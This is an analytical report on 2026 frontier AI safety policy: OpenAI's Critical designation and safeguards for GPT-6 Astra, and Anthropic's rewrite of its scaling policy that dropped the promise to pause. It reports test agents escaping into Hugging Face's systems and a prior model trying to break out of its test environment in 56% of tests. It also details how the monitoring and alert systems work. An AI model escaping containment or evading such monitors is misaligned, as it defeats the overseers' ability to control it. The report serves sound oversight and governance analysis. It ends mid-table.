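These results are good evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. They are weaker evidence that it could do so in "many" critical systems, as the definition requires, because OpenAI's published examples concern browser software and one operating system. The company may have had more evidence than it disclosed, or it may have interpreted the threshold less strictly than the wording suggests. If it interpreted the threshold less strictly, it would have designated Astra Critical sooner than the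 definition required, which is a safer mistake than doing so too late.

### The safeguards on the released model

OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions without authorisation. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse prohibited hacking requests more reliably. In the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

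That comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests whose prompts came from AI attackers instructed to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist particular attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

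A rate of 91.5% is not enough by itself to stop a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a three-in-five chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also kept separate classifiers and account monitoring, which it had added with its earlier High releases and strengthened over time. It also made Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that looked risky.

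To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the July incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, and still solved some tasks legitimately. When an automated reviewer rejected one of its actions in another test, Astra did not try to get around the decision. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

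A model that makes no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true attempt rate as high as about 3%. It may also behave better when it recognises a test. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and to explain more fully how the simulated break-in test related to Astra's training.

OpenAI intended monitoring to catch whatever the training missed. Before the incident, it had mainly monitored the internal work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools. In the new system, small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the system used about 20% as much computing power as the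 models it monitored.

OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. That would be a great improvement on July, when the models were inside Hugging Face's systems for two days, but it still leaves time for damage. Hugging Face's log contained an average of about 350 events an hour over those two days.

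OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, and this monitoring could stop suspicious activity automatically. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It did not let staff use new Astra models until the models had passed alignment tests, and even then it restricted access at first.

OpenAI's remaining safeguard was to limit who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. A small group of testers got access first, and a wider group of defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said these abilities could help defenders find serious weaknesses but could also make attackers more effective. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions and filters would interrupt some legitimate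 work, including work unrelated to security. Hugging Face had the same problem in July while investigating the break-in.

OpenAI released the rest of the model in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that selected organisations received it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers due to follow within days. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the wait frustrated users and that Altman apologised.

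OpenAI released Astra after judging that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm." It announced Astra's scores, which were much better than Sol's on these tests, but did not say what scores it would have required for release.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI made these judgments during a dispute over who was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, summarised the report and argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

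"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, on 18 August. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

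In both accounts, different people were responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people were still a team. OpenAI's answer shows that the leaders had a common manager, but not that they shared staff or assessed models together.

The reported change came about a week before OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, so the company could still reach an inconvenient conclusion under the new arrangement. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership, not the preparedness team, had formal authority over the decision. But they depend on the people who design and run the tests, and OpenAI was losing experienced staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, among several recent departures.

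### A use of the promise to pause, or a short delay?

Fortune described the August measures as the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety. OpenAI interrupted research, delayed its largest training run and devoted substantial computing power to monitoring. At the time, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its main rival, Anthropic, was saying that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI also acted on Astra before it was certain that the model had reached the threshold.

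Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. She thought a delay of a few weeks could be adequate, because it mattered more that developers had enough time to meet reasonable safety standards than that they waited for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. But he expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

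Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, however, called OpenAI's changes the least the company could do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, asked whether OpenAI had acted too late, since its test agents had escaped at least three times in three weeks. The incidents also increased political pressure. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), reported that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

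OpenAI never stopped work on Astra completely. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported early on that the company had paused only some of the work and still intended to release the model. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that it specified one on 7 August, when it listed its new security controls. The required halt would then have ended almost as soon as it began, and OpenAI would only have needed to stop work that lacked those controls, as it said it did.

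That reading of the rule is possible but generous. A list of types of control is a weak standard because it does not establish how well the controls have to work. OpenAI gave a fuller account of the dangers its safeguards had to cover on 1 September, four days after restarting its largest training run. It was also still rewriting the framework that it had expected to finish before any model became Critical. Under a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped development until that work was done.

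The threshold therefore appears to have caused a partial pause in Astra's development and some delay to its release, but not the general halt that the framework's wording suggests. The threshold's effect is hard to isolate because the break-in had already led OpenAI to begin tightening security and slowing its research before it assessed Astra. Without the break-in, OpenAI would have done less of that work by 7 August, and might have needed a longer delay or been tempted to accept weaker safeguards.

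## How the promise to pause was rewritten

Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise to pause six months before OpenAI partly paused Astra's development. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer committed the company to stop training or delay releases whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The old promise already had an exception in case a less careful rival pulled ahead, and OpenAI had given itself a similar one.

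### Escape clauses before 2026

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the policy's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" builds AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent, and AI could help prevent it. A competitor merely being less cautious than Anthropic would not have qualified as an emergency.

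Version 2.0, from October 2024, set a much lower bar. Anthropic might now reduce its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the reasoning that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did reduce its safeguards, the company would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate them.

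In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only after a rival has released a high-risk system.

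Both clauses made the stronger safeguards the default and required the company to justify any departure from them. But each company could also loosen its rules by amending them, without using an escape clause. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its rules so that early signs that a model could copy itself would prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering ASL-3. Anthropic's late change to its security standard in May 2025 was also an ordinary amendment.

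### What version 3.0 requires

Anthropic based the new policy on a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on all the leading developers, so if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The careful company also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

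The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
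| Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and share likely attack routes with policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
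| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, central records of critical development work, and better alignment and jailbreak testing | Strong arguments covering users backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage. It makes no such prediction for the other two thresholds. For automated research, it recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including a company's chief executive, get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had excluded every employee with access to the weights from the threats its own security standard had to protect against.

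The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not "hard commitments". The company will report whether it meets them, and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot achieve it. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of the first goals by launching a group of unconventional security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching projects is an easy goal to meet, but the retention report may have mattered more, since in June Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

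Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, the company must estimate the danger remaining after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from rival models, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Such a report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic. This keeps the duties in the old escape clause, but Anthropic no longer has to wait for a rival to cross a threshold first.

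Outside review is required only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that outsiders could not properly assess its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, board or trust decide whether the redactions are that serious. METR reviewed the February risk report even though Anthropic's models at the time did not require it.

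### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then wait until it can argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a convincing argument for safety. It must then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

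The second condition is especially hard to meet. If Anthropic is 80% confident in the safeguards of each of five such competitors, and those judgments are independent, it can be only 33% confident in all five. A single careless competitor close behind Anthropic would release it from both promises. This is also the situation in which people disagree most about whether a careful company should stop.

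Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, does not put much weight on these conditions either. He has said their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small, because Anthropic rarely knows what safeguards its competitors have or what their unreleased models can do. He did not want to promise an expensive pause that might help nobody.

If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not commit to a delay. Williams and Freund welcomed this promise. They also noted that the policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it makes regardless of what competitors do.

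### The revisions since February

Anthropic published four versions of its policy in the 29 months before version 3.0 took effect. It then published three more in about three months.

Version 3.1, from 2 April, clarified that the research threshold refers to the overall pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. The company could always do so, and the statement does not require it to pause.

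Version 3.2, from 29 April, allowed the trust to request an outside review of a risk report and required the trust to approve the reviewers, so management no longer controls both decisions. Version 3.3, from 26 May, reworded the threshold for novel weapons. It also changed the rules for updating the public on individual models between risk reports. One critic had accused Anthropic of breaking the previous rules with Claude Mythos Preview. None of these versions restored the promise to pause, and the change that followed in July was to the definition of the research threshold.

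### Anthropic's reasons and the record

Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. He has said he never expected policies like Anthropic's to lead to a substantial voluntary pause. In his view, the old policy had led the company to build better safeguards, but its promises about more advanced models had started to do harm.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. The first was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. The evidence from biology supports this, since neither planning trials nor a large laboratory study settled how dangerous the models were. But the old policy had worked despite the ambiguity, because Anthropic added the safeguards when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Ambiguity made it harder to persuade other companies and governments, which is a good reason to doubt that a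 pause by Anthropic would have spread, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could not apply the rule to itself.

The evidence also became much clearer in cybersecurity, first with Mythos Preview and then with Astra. Anthropic could have used a hacking threshold to make the kind of public case it had hoped for, but version 3.0 does not include one.

Anthropic's second reason was that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's finding that security level 5, the highest on RAND's scale, is not currently possible. However, Williams and Freund equate the next standard Anthropic would have had to meet under its old policy with RAND's level 4, one level below Anthropic's example.

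Karnofsky's version of this argument is stronger. In February, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He may well be right, but this means Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected to have to keep it. Anthropic had promised to stop if models advanced faster than safeguards, and Karnofsky thought they probably would.

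The third reason, that governments had been slow to act, fairly described American federal policy in February 2026. California, New York and the European Union had introduced rules based partly on the companies' frameworks, but these mainly required developers to publish their plans and follow them. In June 2026, however, the federal government acted quickly after a security problem alarmed officials, forcing Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and asking OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not use any company's thresholds, so these cases do not show that the thresholds would have persuaded governments.

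The fourth reason, from Karnofsky, was that the old policy discouraged honesty. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, a large sacrifice with little visible benefit to the public. He described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

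This is valuable testimony from someone who saw the decisions being made, but removing the penalty has not made it easy for a company to declare that its model has crossed a threshold. In the autumn of 2026, METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the research threshold, while Anthropic maintained that they had not. Crossing it would no longer have forced the company to pause on its own, but Anthropic still had other reasons to be reluctant, including public alarm and its coming share sale. OpenAI declared Astra Critical under a framework that still attached serious consequences to the label, although the company interpreted those consequences leniently.

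Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would slow its work significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's slowdown in August was the first real test of that prediction, which has held up reasonably well, since the slowdown lasted only weeks and the break-in at Hugging Face caused much of it. He also worried that a company pausing alone would look alarmist and that competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. OpenAI's pause won some praise, but Anthropic did not join it.

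### Critics who had relied on the promise

Few critics thought Anthropic should pause simply because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company should never have published it. He and Mowshowitz accepted that dropping the promise could be right, but argued that Anthropic should lose trust for having made it, because people had made decisions based on it.

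Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz reproduces an older exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, rebuked a critic for saying that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger pointed to the promise on the policy's second page, which stated when it would. He also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause.

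After the rewrite, Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy stated its limits clearly, not that the limits could never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, agreed that critics were taking that exchange out of context. But he conceded that Anthropic's early text and many of its employees had made the promises sound much firmer than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

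Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, asked whether Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas thought it had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the last suggestion, saying the company had hoped that showing such commitments worked would make them easier to turn into law.

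The timing makes these complaints more serious. Thomas said many staff could see early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025. That spring, Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy and activated ASL-3 under it. It still described the policy as a commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Companies often discuss changes they never make, and Mowshowitz was told the board had approved this one only very recently. Even so, outsiders kept relying on the promise for a year while people inside the company worked on replacing it.

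Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, said he had never had the slightest confidence in Anthropic's policy. As far as he could recall, AI companies had broken every promise to do something expensive for safety as soon as it came due, with one exception. Some readers looked for a public prediction of his about the policy and found none, though Habryka remembered him making such predictions to Anthropic staff in 2024. Yudkowsky's claim about broken promises is too strong overall, because Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised, but the claim fits the promise to pause much better.

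Anthropic's defenders questioned whether the promise had been worth keeping. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn and said it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said the company had misjudged what politics would be like by 2026 and was looking for more effective promises. Karnofsky objected to treating any loosening of a policy as dishonourable, because companies would then avoid ambitious promises or keep bad ones. He wanted people to judge each change on its merits.

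Ordinary safety rules should change when they turn out to be badly designed, but a promise to pause is useful mainly because it is supposed to hold even when keeping it hurts the company. If a company can withdraw the promise whenever it expects that harm, outsiders learn what the company intends now but little about what it will do later. Mowshowitz therefore argued that Anthropic should now say what it intends to do and stop using the word "committed". He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

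Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on publishing risks and plans, but he feared that without a threshold that could halt development, danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Risk reports could make this worse if each one concludes that the risk is only slightly higher than before.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, first reacted badly to the rewrite but then became more positive. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have drawn intense public scrutiny and possibly action from regulators. Anthropic would probably cause less alarm by admitting in a risk report that the danger is too high but arguing for release anyway.

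Williams and Freund became less worried partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it until the last moment and then used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more information. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard.

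They suggested that Anthropic make the new policy firmer by promising a minimum level of staff or spending for its roadmap goals, or by requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Both measures would cost far less than a pause and would not depend on what rivals do. They added that Anthropic should also campaign harder for regulation if it really believes that companies cannot solve the problem alone. Version 3.2 gave the trust more power over outside reviews, but Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

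Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their policies without publishing more in return. OpenAI had not clearly done so by the end of 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and published a separate document on its legal duties.

### OpenAI's rules after Astra

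OpenAI began rewriting its own framework after the break-in at Hugging Face and the first evidence about Astra. Constantin (2026) reported the revision on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing version. It does not appear to have published the replacement by early December.

On 28 September, OpenAI published its guidelines for training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, each document would be a full safety case, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

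The guidelines cover how a model learns to behave, how well its environment contains it, and how staff monitor it. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how safety cases are reviewed. Someone from outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including research heads or vice presidents, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

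Once training has begun, a run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing all affected runs. After a serious incident, it is supposed to publish its findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

These rules avoid some of the trouble with thresholds because they apply to every leading training run, without anyone first having to prove that a model is dangerous. Individual vetoes are also a stronger check than the existing framework, under which OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety group's advice. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a team can restart a run after an alert once it has dealt with the cause. The rules are better suited to preventing another escape like the one in July than to holding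 back a model for months because nobody knows how to make it safe.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and was working on a framework to formalize them. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its approach as a series of protections, from isolated environments during research to misuse safeguards on released products.

### The proposal for shared thresholds

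In October 2026, OpenAI also argued that companies should not have to slow down alone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by developers, with governments changing developers' incentives and helping with monitoring. The company promised detailed proposals soon.

OpenAI published a first outline on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI developers to agree on these limits. The limits could rise over time, but at each threshold a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further.

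*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises how these checks might work. The first would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity and other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

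Perplexity has some advantages as a shared measure. It takes little computing power to calculate and changes gradually, whereas many tests of dangerous abilities become useless once models get nearly everything right. But developers would have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data, and allow for the different ways their models divide text into pieces. The score is also a poor guide to what a model can do with tools or after reinforcement learning. OpenAI had written in 2025 that improvements in reasoning sometimes let it make models more capable without a major new training run. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

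The proposal does not set the first threshold or specify what evidence would pass the monitoring check. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, dismissed it in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the text so far, since a limit without a number or an enforcer cannot stop anyone. But it may be premature to dismiss the proposal, because it is an opening offer to competitors, who would have to negotiate those details anyway.

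The table gives the status of the two companies' rules and proposals in early December 2026.

| Document | Status | Power to stop development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 as later revised | In force | Only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close competitors have strong safeguards |
| Anthropic's roadmap | In force as a set of public goals | None |
| Anthropic's recommendations for the industry | Proposed | None unless the conditions for delay apply |
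| OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework | Apparently still in force, with a rewrite announced | Yes, at the Critical level |
| OpenAI's September training guidelines | Partly in use, not yet formal policy | Yes, through vetoes and unanswered alerts |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Proposed | Not yet defined |

An agreement on shared thresholds could also revive part of Anthropic's old promise. Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have better protections, but it currently has little way to get that evidence. Shared tests with published results could provide it, but only if every close competitor took part.

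## Whether the releases show that conditional policies work

In the autumn of 2023, when no model was near a threshold, supporters and critics of Anthropic's first policy wrote down what they expected such policies to do. Their expectations can be compared with what happened when models crossed thresholds in 2025 and 2026.

### What supporters expected

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, called such policies "pauses done right". He argued that a plain call for a pause leaves open when the pause should end, whereas a conditional policy states in advance what would stop development and what would let it resume. In the successful outcome he described, companies would promise to stop development if tests gave certain results, and governments would turn those promises into law. By the time models might be able to take control from people, researchers would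 understand them well enough to check that they were safe. If researchers could not yet do this, companies would have to stop until they could.

Only the first part of the route Hubinger described has happened. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety policies by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting a release among the features these policies share. But the laws that followed mostly require companies to publish a policy and obey it. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Hubinger said people should put less weight on that route, because it depended on strict regulation that he now thought extremely unlikely. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet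 have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Hubinger had also thought that companies would accept strict conditions more easily if they applied only to future models, since people give up possible profits more readily than present ones. He was right that companies would accept such conditions, but the same reasoning suggests that a company will want to renegotiate as the future model gets close. Anthropic withdrew its promise when its leaders thought they might reach the higher thresholds within two years.

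METR had more modest aims. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it argued that such policies would help developers decide which protections to work on first and give regulators tested practices to borrow. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient on their own. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, wanted much the same things, along with more agreement about what the risks were.

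These expectations have held up better. METR thought more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and OpenAI published its framework in under three months. Companies also built new safeguards. Regulators adopted the requirement to have a policy, though Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that no law was close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. The European Union's code of practice perhaps comes nearest. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they judge that themselves.

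METR's example of a good rule was stricter than the rules companies later applied. Under that example, a developer whose model could help with biological weapons would have to make it impossible for users to get that help, or keep the model from everyone, including its own staff. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard allowed for some successful jailbreaks, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with known weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse for hacking.

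Paul Christiano, whom Anthropic had credited with the general scheme, expected conditional policies to create urgency about safeguards and make a pause more likely if the safeguards were late. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he estimated that very good policies, carried out effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. His main worry was whether developers would do that. He particularly valued several parts of Anthropic's policy, including the specific test results that would trigger ASL-3 and the requirement to define ASL-4 and its tests before training models beyond ASL-3. Anthropic withdrew the ASL-4 requirement weeks before it released Claude Opus 4. It then applied ASL-3 to the model because it could not rule out that the model needed it, not because the model had passed a fixed score.

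### What critics expected

In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil of Control AI, a campaign group, argued that the policies would let companies keep building more powerful models with nobody to stop them. Companies, they argued, would treat models as safe until someone proved them dangerous, and would judge for themselves how much risk to accept. They also thought the tests were inadequate and that the safeguards for the most dangerous models did not exist.

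At the first crossings, Anthropic and OpenAI added protections because they could not rule out danger, so critics were wrong that developers would wait for proof. The criticism fits the threshold for automated AI research better. METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it, but Anthropic disagreed, and nothing in its policy required it to act on METR's doubts.

Miotti and Wasil's point about missing safeguards mainly concerned systems beyond ASL-3. Filters made biological misuse by novices considerably harder, but nobody has shown how a company can protect model weights from a determined state while developing models at full speed. Karnofsky gave this as a reason for abandoning the old promise. So the critics underestimated the safeguards companies could build for the first threshold, but they were largely right about the next one.

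In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Siméon Campos objected most to the exception for companies with reckless rivals. He called it a "white knight clause" and said it killed the commitments, because every company thinks of itself as the responsible one. He also doubted that an alarming estimate of biological risk would ever make Anthropic stop for two years. No company has announced that it is using such an exception. Anthropic instead rewrote its policy, giving its rivals' behaviour as one reason, which had a similar effect without requiring it to declare an emergency.

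In the 2023 dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discussed whether companies would follow through. Habryka distinguished a document that describes what a company expects to do from one that binds it, and thought that companies would avoid putting anything real into a binding one. Both guessed that Anthropic had about a 60% chance of producing ASL-4 tests and fairly specific safeguards within two years, provided that no model triggered ASL-3 first. Opus 4 did so after about a year and a half, so the forecast no longer applied. But Habryka feared that people would stop pressing Anthropic because of a promise that never materialised, and Anthropic had not produced the ASL-4 tests when Opus 4 arrived.

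### Three readings of the same releases

The most favourable reading of the record is that the thresholds made companies build safeguards they would otherwise have neglected. The best testimony for this comes from Karnofsky, who says researchers gave priority to Anthropic's classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to make models resist jailbreaks. Getting the rest of the company to cooperate was harder. Engineers had to fit the filters into the product, other staff had to deal with annoyed customers and requests for exemptions, and the cloud companies that sell Claude had to run the same filters. A published goal with a named officer in charge made it harder for busy teams to put off this work.

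Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral source. But his account is more credible than a simple success story would be, because he also says that the same policy distorted the company's security work and that he is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it got.

A second interpretation is that the promise to pause has barely been tested, because the companies already had safeguards they considered good enough when they announced most of the crossings. A release in those circumstances shows that a company can prepare for a threshold it sees coming, but gives little evidence of what it would do if it were unprepared. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an unused and untested power to stop is "a claim, not a fact". They would rather a company admit that it has never stopped anything than describe its procedure for stopping.

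Sceptics think companies loosen the policies under pressure, because the same company writes the policy, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and approves the safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this criticism of voluntary commitments generally, adding that companies revise them unilaterally and face commercial pressure to weaken them when a rival weakens its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

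The sceptics can also cite *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%, so the scores are not low simply because the criteria were impossible for AI companies to meet. Most policies explained reasonably well how the company decides whether to release a model. But seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development.

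Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which is a weak guide to what they do. On governance, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%, but two months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI partly paused development of Astra the following summer, and Google kept strong biological safeguards on a model it had judged to be below the threshold.

| Evidence | If thresholds produced the safeguards | If the pause is untested | If the policies bend |
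|---|---|---|---|
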